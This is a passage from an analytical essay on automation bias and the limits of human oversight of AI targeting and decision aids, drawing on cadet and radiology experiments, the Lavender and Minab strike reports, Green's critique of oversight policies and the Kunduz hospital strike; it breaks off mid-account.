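Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a task in which they could check the answer. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who were 25 or under, had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

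In the easier rounds, where all the identifying features were visible, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. These percentages understate the problem because they appear to include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as performance in practice rounds. Even these rates include people who had already chosen the wrong answer and so had no reason to switch.

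Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which is harder to believe. The advice was correct only about half the time, so the cadets would have had to reject almost nine out of ten correct recommendations, even though they had identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly during practice. The researchers probably counted cadets as following advice only if they switched answers, so a cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would have been recorded as rejecting correct advice. The published figures therefore don't yield a reliable score.

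More encouragingly, the cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still undergoing tests, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or a machine. But the cadets were volunteers doing a 12-minute survey for a small course credit, and the experiment couldn't detect errors of omission.

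People in Holbrook's experiments may have deferred so much more than the cadets because they couldn't check the robot's opinion against anything, whereas the cadets had a guide to the aircraft. This explanation is plausible but not certain, since the participants and tasks differed in other ways too. If it's right, an overseer with her own evidence is much less likely to become a rubber stamp.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues studied advice about values instead of facts in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025). For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would kill about 6 million people, and sacrificing all the civilians would kill about 4 million.

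After their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The robot and human advisers were about equally persuasive: 20 of the 41 cadets advised by the robot changed, as did 10 of the 21 advised by the human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed again, 16 of them back to their original choice.

These choices have no agreed right answer, so the cadets can't be scored as rubber stamps. The experiment also had no group that chose again without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, lawyers and campaigners often say that a person must decide how to weigh civilian deaths in an attack, and about half of these cadets changed their choices when an adviser suggested a different weighting. A human adviser had the same effect, so the cause was probably not a special trust in machines.

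### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping in war concerns Lavender, a program that Israel's army used to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported the allegation in April 2024, citing anonymous intelligence officers.

According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists early in the war, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the program had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp", and reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The officers knew the program made what the army regarded as errors in about 10 percent of cases.

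In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover cites the Guardian's report that Lavender had identified 37,000 potential targets. According to Fortune (2024), +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the newspaper was not a fully independent check on the story.

If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, the program wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking all 37,000 people for twenty seconds each would take one officer about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of work. At half an hour each, it would take about nine years. This difference explains why short checks were tempting, but it doesn't excuse them, because the army could have assigned more officers or approved fewer targets.

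Checking only a person's sex would also catch very few mistakes, because most of the people wrongly on such a list would presumably be men with a loose connection to an armed group. If 10 of every 100 people on the list are there wrongly, and one of those ten is a woman, an officer who rejects only her catches a tenth of the mistakes, a score of 0.1.

The army did not deny that Lavender existed, but it disputed the officers' account of how they used it. The Conversation quotes its reply that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the relevant definitions under international law. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that in both accounts the program gathers and sorts data, and that the dispute is over whether anyone properly analyses the result before a strike. Both accounts could be true, because the army was describing what its rules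 required and the officers were describing what they did.

In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues say they think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they say Lavender's use instead reflected the levels of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Either way, automation bias doesn't explain most of what happened very well. If commanders excused officers from checking, or accepted lower-confidence targets, they had decided in advance how many mistakes to tolerate.

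Complacency may have contributed. One source, whom Common Dreams calls B., said officers had done checks at first, which suggests they checked less as they got used to the program.

It is documented that Lavender existed and that the army used it to help find targets. The 20 seconds, the 10 percent and the lack of any duty to examine the raw data are allegations. They are worth taking seriously because they come from people who apparently took part, but outsiders can't inspect the records.

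### Targeting in Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and lets staff plan strikes in one program. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

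A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each approval may have taken longer, because many people can work at once and planners may have examined some targets long before the war. Former officials told O'Connor that the humans behind these systems may be unable to keep up. This is an informed opinion, and confirming it would require records of who reviewed each target and for how long.

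Investigators have looked most closely at the first-day strike on a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths, and other counts differ somewhat. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault and that the military had opened a formal investigation. By July, the administration had not directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026).

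Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the UN mission's finding of "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. He reports that the mission also rejected the idea that missiles meant for a neighbouring military site had hit the school by accident. American forces could still have made a targeting error by aiming at the school, mistakenly believing it was military.

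The accounts of what went wrong mostly agree that the intelligence was outdated. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, explains that the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it. The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not exchange the information. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

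The role of AI is much less certain. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was probably an ordinary human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. In September, Bloomberg reported a different view from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article summarising Bloomberg's investigation, names only AI in its headline but lists four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI.

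Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He may well be right, but we still wouldn't know whether that person could have recognised a mistake.

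Semafor suggests that the reviewers probably couldn't have caught the mistake. If they had only the outdated information and no comparison of old and new satellite images, they would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. If that is what happened, even a careful, unhurried reviewer with no bias towards machines would have approved the strike. The reviewers' score for mistakes of this kind would have been close to 0 because they relied on the same bad record as the program they were checking.

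Better image recognition might not have helped either, because a program can recognise a building and still have the wrong information about who uses it. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects and human analysts 84 percent, but these figures are old and measure only object recognition.

Other evidence about Maven's effects is thin. Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. This is a fair challenge to the program's advocates, but a rise in deaths after the military adopted AI doesn't show that AI caused it, because the number and kind of strikes may also have changed.

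The Pentagon's inquiry could answer some of these questions. Lawmakers said the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April, but Central Command, which ran the war, held on to it, according to KEYT. The report was still unpublished in late October. To show whether the reviewers were rubber stamps, it would need to include what they saw, how long they had and how often they rejected other targets that turned out to be wrong.

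Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. This could help if the software compares recent satellite images with older ones and alerts someone to a new wall or entrance. Software that only rereads the existing target file would have confirmed the school in Minab as a military site.

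## Whether expertise keeps overseers from rubber-stamping

If overseers approve a machine's mistakes, an obvious remedy is to replace them with people who know more. The argument for doing so is short:

1. Overseers approve a machine's mistakes because they can't recognise them.
2. Experts can recognise them.
3. So experts won't approve them.

The conclusion that expertise prevents rubber-stamping follows only if overseers approve mistakes mainly out of ignorance. An officer who is afraid of blame may know that a building is a school and still approve the strike.

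The argument also depends on what kind of expertise the experts have, since someone can easily have one kind and lack the others. An image analyst with twenty years' experience telling barracks from schools knows the task. An engineer may know the machine, for example that a program confuses the two whenever a building has a high wall. An officer who has reviewed hundreds of the program's recommendations and later learned which were wrong has practice at judging when to distrust it.

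### Do overseers defer because they don't know better?

Some deference comes from ignorance of the task. The civilians in the cadet study came from a survey experiment described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries did the same aircraft task. People who got none of the five practice aircraft right changed their answer after an AI's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for people who got all five right. Some of that difference is sensible, because someone who can't do a task has good reason to take advice about it.

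But experts also defer to automation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experimental literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and their manual work competed with the automated task for their attention, and even someone who knows what to look for can run short of attention.

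AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which radiologists typically found 71 percent of cancers, but only 39 percent when the AI wrongly suggested that there was none. They also looked at those cases less. A radiologist's knowledge of tumours can't help her with a part of the image she doesn't examine. Similarly, an analyst who would recognise a playground in a picture may miss it if the program's label gives her no reason to look there.

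People may also notice a mistake and leave it because correcting it is tiresome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting them took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably. A targeting program that requires one click to approve a building as a target but a written explanation to reject it would create the same problem for an expert.

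### Knowledge of the task

The best-known test of whether experience protects people from automation bias is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct so that the radiologists would come to trust the system. Of the remaining forty, twelve were wrong.

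The results also allow a rough calculation of the rubber-stamping score, which is the share of wrong recommendations someone refuses minus the share of right recommendations they refuse. A radiologist who gave the correct rating after a wrong recommendation must have refused it, as must one who gave a wrong rating after a correct recommendation. The calculated scores are minimums because a radiologist could also refuse a wrong recommendation and then choose a different wrong rating.

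| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.06 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.28 |

When the program's suggestions were wrong, experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms. The experienced and inexperienced groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right. An armed force that judged its overseers on ordinary days, when the program makes few mistakes, might therefore conclude that experience adds nothing and staff the job with beginners.

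These figures somewhat exaggerate deference because they compare wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice. Correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists, so part of the drop is the loss of that help. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem by having nine readers examine the same brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. That is encouraging, though if the groups were equal in size, only three readers were very experienced.

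Other medical studies also suggest that less experienced people are more easily misled by AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback on X-rays lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for all participants. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* concludes that young pathologists are the most vulnerable. In a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that trainees at the higher of two training levels had about 91 percent lower odds of automation bias. The sample was small, though, and the trainees read written descriptions instead of images.

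The most favourable evidence for expertise comes from comparing experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work, as did three others that found only weak signs of bias. Many of the studies that found more bias used online workers paid per task, who earn more by finishing quickly.

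This comparison supports using experts, but it doesn't show that their knowledge was the reason they did better. Experts doing their own kind of work also care more about the result. If motivation was the reason, an expert who has stopped caring by her two-hundredth building may do no better than an online worker.

Experts can also make worse decisions by refusing good advice. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes American judges who receive software's estimates of whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Judges often override recommendations to release people, which has increased detention, and they do so more harshly for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. These judges know the law and are free to disagree with the software, so they are not rubber stamps in the usual sense, but rejecting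 advice improves a decision only when the advice is wrong.

### Knowledge of the machine

Horowitz and Kahn tested whether people who know more about AI, and so may be more aware of its mistakes, check its advice more carefully. They scored each person's background in AI by combining a short quiz, how much the person had heard about AI, and their experience of programming and of using AI applications. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that people with the least background changed their answers after the AI's advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most.

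They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. Someone who has never dealt with AI may distrust it, while someone who has used a few applications may trust it too much. If that is right, a short introductory course could make an overseer more likely to defer to the AI.

The curve is weaker evidence for that than it looks. Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already had different backgrounds in AI, and those people may have differed in other ways too. Only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so the estimate for the most knowledgeable depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. One result does suggest better judgement among people with more background in AI. For those who had done poorly during practice, the share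 of AI-prompted changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one, instead of the reverse, rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as their background increased.

The West Point cadets in the later experiment resisted wrong advice better than the civilians. They also knew more about AI and were more sceptical of it. More civilians agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed. The cadets' knowledge may not explain their better resistance, however. When Kahn and colleagues accounted for several differences between people at once, neither background in AI nor skill in the practice rounds measurably predicted who would follow wrong advice; only being a cadet did. Military training, motivation or the kind of person who attends West Point could explain the difference. But the cadets followed wrong advice only 20 times in total, so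 the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect of knowledge.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. The other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and their diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower after adjustment.

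Because only three cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. Part of that loss again arose because this group didn't get the correct advice. The trial had no untrained doctors, so we can't tell whether the course helped. But twenty hours of training, a medical degree, more than twelve minutes per case and complete freedom to ignore the AI were not enough to protect doctors from its mistakes.

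None of these studies tested whether it helps an overseer to know about a particular weakness, as she would from the engineer's warning about ships' radars in the coastal example. An overseer with a specific warning knows where to look, but one with only a general warning would have to be equally suspicious of everything, which she can't keep up for a whole shift.

### Practice with a machine that fails

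An overseer who rarely sees a machine fail has little chance to learn what its failures look like. Suppose a program gets one recommendation in a thousand wrong and an officer reviews forty a day. She will see a mistake about once every 25 working days, and may never learn that it was one. If trainers give her a practice list in which one recommendation in ten is wrong, and tell her afterwards which ones were, she can study twenty mistakes in a five-day week at the same pace.

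Dratsch and colleagues instead began with ten correct suggestions in a row. Most real overseers start in a similar way, since a program that an armed force has adopted will usually be right at first.

Experiments with simulated industrial plants suggest that meeting a few failures in training makes people check an automated aid's advice more thoroughly, though it doesn't remove the risk of rubber-stamping. Green concludes from the wider research that training reduces some aspects of automation bias but cannot eliminate it. Parasuraman and Manzey found that the bias persisted after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

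Failure training can go wrong in at least two ways. If every tenth recommendation is wrong during training, an officer may learn to refuse too many, which would lower her score even if she caught more mistakes. So trainers need to tell her how often the real program fails and mark her down for refusing good recommendations. She will also learn to recognise only the failures that the trainers thought of. Practising with false ballistic missiles would have better prepared a Patriot crew for Karbala, but practising only with faulty transponders might not have.

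The benefit may also fade. After a month in which the program is right every time, the officer has new reason to think checking is wasted effort. Planting mistakes in her ordinary work would maintain the habit of checking better than a yearly course, because she could lose the habit between courses.

### From hospitals and surveys to weapons

Medicine is a useful comparison because doctors also interpret ambiguous images, use imperfect software and make decisions that can kill. But an overseer of weapons usually works in worse conditions. A biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right about a tumour, but nobody may ever find out who was in a bombed building. Overseers also have to deal with enemies who hide, build decoys and try to fool sensors.

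Much of what a targeting officer needs to know isn't in the image. An excellent radiologist can often see a tumour by looking closely enough at a scan, but even an excellent image analyst needs other sources to tell whether the people under a roof are soldiers.

The experiments differ from war in ways that could make overseers look more or less careful than they would be in combat. Errors were very frequent, appearing in 12 of 40 suggestions in the mammography experiment and in half the cases in the trial in Pakistan. Overseers who see mistakes that often are more likely to become suspicious than those who see one a month. The participants also weren't exhausted or under fire. On the other hand, no patient would suffer if they were wrong, and people may check more carefully when a mistake would kill someone.

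The aircraft task is closer to identifying a target, and the cadets are closer to the people who would do that. But the task is much less like deciding whether an attack is proportionate.

The percentages don't carry over to weapons, so they can't be used to predict how many bad strikes an officer would approve. People who know a task are harder to mislead, but many of them still follow wrong advice. This pattern appears in different tasks and groups, so it probably applies to weapons too. Experts in hospitals follow wrong advice, and nothing about a command post makes it likely that experts there would be immune.

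### What experts need besides knowledge

An expert can use what she knows only if she also has time, a manageable workload, information that doesn't come from the machine, authority to refuse, and feedback on past decisions. Having more of one doesn't make up for lacking another. For example, an analyst who has an hour to assess each building but no recent picture of it is no better off than one who has twenty seconds.

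Experts need time to use what they know. Suppose an analyst can tell a school from a barracks by comparing the yard, the entrances and the pattern of traffic, which takes her three minutes. If she has only twenty seconds, she has to rely on the program's label, as a beginner would. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, reports that earlier findings on time pressure conflict and that the effect may depend on the task. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers more often in harder rounds, but those rounds varied both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time. More time also doesn't help an overseer who spends it looking at the same misleading screen.

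Expert overseers need a manageable workload. An experienced air-defence officer who supervises an automatic gun while answering two radios and tracking friendly aircraft may miss a false alarm that she would recognise at once during a quiet exercise. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about competing tasks directly supports this concern. The remedy is to give some of those tasks to somebody else. Automating them could increase her workload if she then has to supervise that automation as well.

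Expert reviewers need information that doesn't come from the machine. If the reviewers at Minab had only the outdated record, even the best analyst could only have approved the strike or refused on a guess. To check the record, she would have needed a recent satellite image, a report from someone who knew the town, or even an ordinary map that showed a school.

Some evidence suggests that a second source helps. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, together with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The ratings averaged the judgements of three language models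 from different families. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points.

The trial can't separate the effect of the test result from that of the traffic light. But the traffic light marked the particular recommendations that deserved a closer look, which a general course can't do. An armed force could similarly have separately built programs assess each target. As with the two sensors in the valley, this would help only if the programs made different mistakes.

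Designers can also ask overseers to decide before they see the machine's recommendation. Green lists this among the more promising ideas, and some experiments have found that it improves results. But participants in Holbrook's drone experiments also answered first, and most still switched when the robot disagreed. Answering first gives an expert a reason to hold her position only if she had good evidence for it.

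Expert overseers need the authority to refuse approval without penalty. If an analyst is ordered to treat a target list as approved, she can only sign or disobey, even when she is certain that a building on it is a school. Her expertise then makes signing harder on her conscience but has no effect on the strike.

There is less direct evidence about protecting refusals than about information. Dratsch said in an article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that automation bias can decrease when people feel accountable for their decisions. Much depends on which decisions they have to account for. Green mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. This may prevent careless refusals, but it also makes agreeing with the machine the easiest and safest choice. Requiring a short reason for approvals as well would at least make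 approving and refusing equally inconvenient.

The problem may be worse for someone who supervises a weapon and only has a veto. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame others less for harm caused by inaction than for the same harm caused by an action. An overseer may therefore expect less blame for letting a mistaken attack proceed than for stopping a sound one. To balance this, her superiors would have to investigate harmful failures to veto as seriously as harmful vetoes.

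**Feedback on past decisions.** Suppose an officer has approved 500 strikes, of which ten (2 percent) were mistakes. If investigators find one mistake in five and always tell her, she hears about two. She may reasonably conclude that her judgement is excellent. Her experience has then made her more confident but taught her little about when the program fails.

People who use a system at work can misjudge it badly. Green cites research on London police who used live facial recognition and judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. A targeting officer also gets one-sided feedback. She may learn from an investigation what happened at a building she approved as a target, but if she refused a target and nobody struck it, she may never learn whether she was right. Armed forces could check a sample of refused targets against later intelligence, or test officers with planted cases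 whose answers they already know.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 laws, policies and other official documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, mainly in fields such as criminal justice and welfare. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that people keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He concludes that most evidence shows people can't reliably do what any of these policies require.

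His more serious charge is that such policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency buys software because it is supposedly more accurate than people, and when critics point to its errors, the agency replies that a person checks every decision. If that person can't catch the errors, the agency has deflected the criticism without fixing the problem.

Green's clearest example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court let judges use COMPAS scores in sentencing, with a warning about possible errors, because the judges kept their discretion. It then upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular. A score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does change sentences,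 the court had to ask whether it was good enough for that.

A defence ministry could argue in the same way. It could justify a program that lists two hundred buildings by saying that the program finds targets faster, and answer critics by saying that an officer makes every decision. But giving the officer enough time to decide properly would remove much of the speed, and without that time her approval is a poor answer to the critics.

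The overseer can also take blame that belongs to the people who bought the system. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work and disciplined the detective and his commanding officer, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. At that rate, an investigator would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated better, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible for giving them such a system.

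Green agrees that better training and design are likely to improve oversight somewhat. But he sees a basic mismatch in the job, because agencies adopt software that outperforms people and then ask the same people to check it. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one yourself.

That is too pessimistic as a general claim. An overseer can help by catching some of the program's mistakes, even if she isn't more accurate overall. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and an officer who would do worse on her own refuses 25 of the wrong ones and 1 percent of the right ones, or about ten. She halves the number of mistaken approvals. She can do this if she has information that the program lacks. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening program's errors.

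Another reply is that people should make decisions about killing even if they don't make them more accurately. Human Rights Watch makes a moral argument of this kind. But the argument depends on the person exercising judgement, which someone who rubber-stamps decisions doesn't do. Green's criticism therefore also applies to a government that uses the moral argument to justify putting someone in front of a screen.

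Green also rejects letting machines decide alone, so it would be unfair to answer him by asking whether he would prefer that. He proposes that before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports any human oversight the agency proposes. The public would then have to review and approve the plan.

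Armed forces already do part of this through weapons reviews and, in the United States, the senior review, which covers operators' training and controls. Green's standard would also require the officials to see results from trials that tested trained overseers on known mistakes, with the screens and time they would have in war. If those overseers approved most of the mistakes, the department couldn't cite their presence as a safeguard. The standard would also have to cover programs that only recommend targets, which the current directive probably doesn't.

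Public approval is harder to apply to weapons because publishing details of what fools a program would help an enemy fool it. A legislature could examine the trials in a closed session and publish only the rates at which overseers caught mistakes and refused sound targets. This would be less democratic than Green's proposal but considerably more democratic than current US practice.

Green also argues that perfect oversight can't justify a system that would be wrong to use even if it were accurate, and that oversight could make such a system harder to oppose. His examples include police surveillance, but the ICRC's objection to autonomous weapons that target people raises a similar issue. Even if a government showed that its overseers catch nearly every misidentified civilian, the ICRC could still reasonably ask how the weapon would recognise a soldier who is trying to surrender.

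## Whether people from several disciplines catch more errors

Suppose each of three reviewers catches 60 percent of a program's wrong recommendations. If one reviewer's miss doesn't make another's more likely, all three miss an error 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4 percent of the time, so together they catch about 94 percent. If they all rely on the same screen and miss the same errors, together they catch only 60 percent.

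Most groups fall in between. Suppose that 30 percent of the errors don't show on the screen because the record behind it is out of date. Each reviewer catches none of those and about 86 percent of the rest, which is still 60 percent overall. Three reviewers who check the visible errors independently catch nearly all of them, or about 70 percent of the total, and adding ten more reviewers would not noticeably raise that figure.

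The argument for mixing disciplines is that people with different training notice different things. Suppose a third of the errors concern what a building is used for, a third how the weapon will behave and a third what the law protects. Each specialist catches 90 percent of the errors in her own field and 45 percent in the other two, or 60 percent overall, as before. If team members work independently, an analyst, an engineer and a lawyer together catch 97 percent of the errors, while three analysts catch 89 percent.

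People with different training can still make the same error if they rely on the same information. The outdated record on the school in Minab could have misled all three specialists. The analyst would have identified the school as a military site, the engineer would have confirmed that the weapon suited such a site, and the lawyer would have advised that a military site is a lawful target.

### Two people at one screen

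*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) tested whether two people resist automation bias better than one. Skitka's longer report for NASA, *Automation*, describes the set-up. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They flew simulated flights with a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't.

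The pairs did no better than the people working alone. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two people had checked the instructions independently, and either could have stopped the other, a pair would have followed only about 1.8 of the six wrong ones.

The experiment tested the effect of adding a second person with the same training, so it doesn't show whether someone from another discipline would catch more errors. Both members of a pair watched the same display. One pressed all the buttons, while the other also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit. A parallel study found the same bias in crews of professional pilots, but it included no pilots working alone for comparison.

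Warning participants about automation bias reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after standard training. Telling them that they must verify every instruction made no measurable difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" next to each one. None of these measures reduced the number of events they missed.

A second person may even make the first less careful. People feel less responsible for a task when others share it, and they often put in less effort, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. If sharing the work cut each reviewer's catch rate from 60 to 30 percent, three independent reviewers would together catch 66 percent of the errors, only slightly more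 than the 60 percent one reviewer would catch alone.

People can also shift responsibility to the machine. In another of Skitka's experiments, participants who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for a task followed more of its wrong instructions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may simply feel more accountable. The researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so writing a reviewer's name on a form may not be enough.

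There seem to be no experiments from 2025 or 2026 on teams overseeing AI, so the recent evidence comes from individuals. In *AI Knows Best?*, when the AI labelled a case wrongly, tutors misjudged it 66 percent of the time and lay people 75.5 percent. Both groups made fewer such mistakes without the AI. If a tutor and a lay person erred independently, both would be wrong on about half of those cases. If the lay person also erred on every case the tutor got wrong, the figure would be 66 percent. The experiment doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth, but it does show that the same wrong label can mislead people with different training.

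*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) raises a similar worry about peer reviewers. If they all receive AI suggestions, their opinions may converge even though people still write the reviews. The paper calls for experiments on this but doesn't report any.

### The hospital in Kunduz

Neither of the following strikes involved an autonomous weapon, but in both of them several people took part in a decision that killed civilians.

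Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired 211 rounds at a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. American investigators counted at least 30 deaths, and MSF (2016) later counted 42, including 14 of its staff. The crew meant to hit a former intelligence headquarters about 400 metres away, which Afghan forces believed the Taliban held.

Hickman (2016), in *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres*, and Campbell (2015), in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*, describe what each group knew:

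| Who | What they knew | What they didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters staff | The hospital's coordinates, which were on the list of protected sites | That the gunship was aiming at those coordinates |
| Gunship crew | What the compound looked like, and that nobody there seemed hostile | That it was a hospital, and that the ground team couldn't see it |
| American ground commander and the soldier directing the aircraft | The correct coordinates of the intended target | Which compound the crew was watching |
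| Afghan force | What the intended target looked like | Which compound the crew was watching |

The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early without its usual briefing or the list of protected sites, and its data link failed on the way. To avoid a missile threat, it circled about eight miles away, where its sensors placed the correct coordinates in an empty field. The crew picked out the nearest large compound, which was the hospital, and asked whether it was the target. The soldier directing the aircraft and the commander, both Americans, could see neither the hospital nor the intended target. The soldier asked the commander, who asked the Afghans, and the crew was told yes within 15 seconds.

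Once the gunship had moved closer, a sensor operator entered the coordinates again and saw a different compound, which was the correct one. He asked for confirmation before anyone declared the people at the first compound hostile. The navigator replied "Copy" and the pilot did not respond. The navigator asked the ground team for a better description, but told them that the coordinates led to a field and did not mention the second compound. The team described an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital matched this description well enough that one crew member later wrote that they had known "with 100% certainty" that they had the right place.

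The Afghan convoy was about 9 kilometres from the target, but the commander on the ground heard gunfire and believed the convoy was under attack near the target. He asked the gunship to strike.

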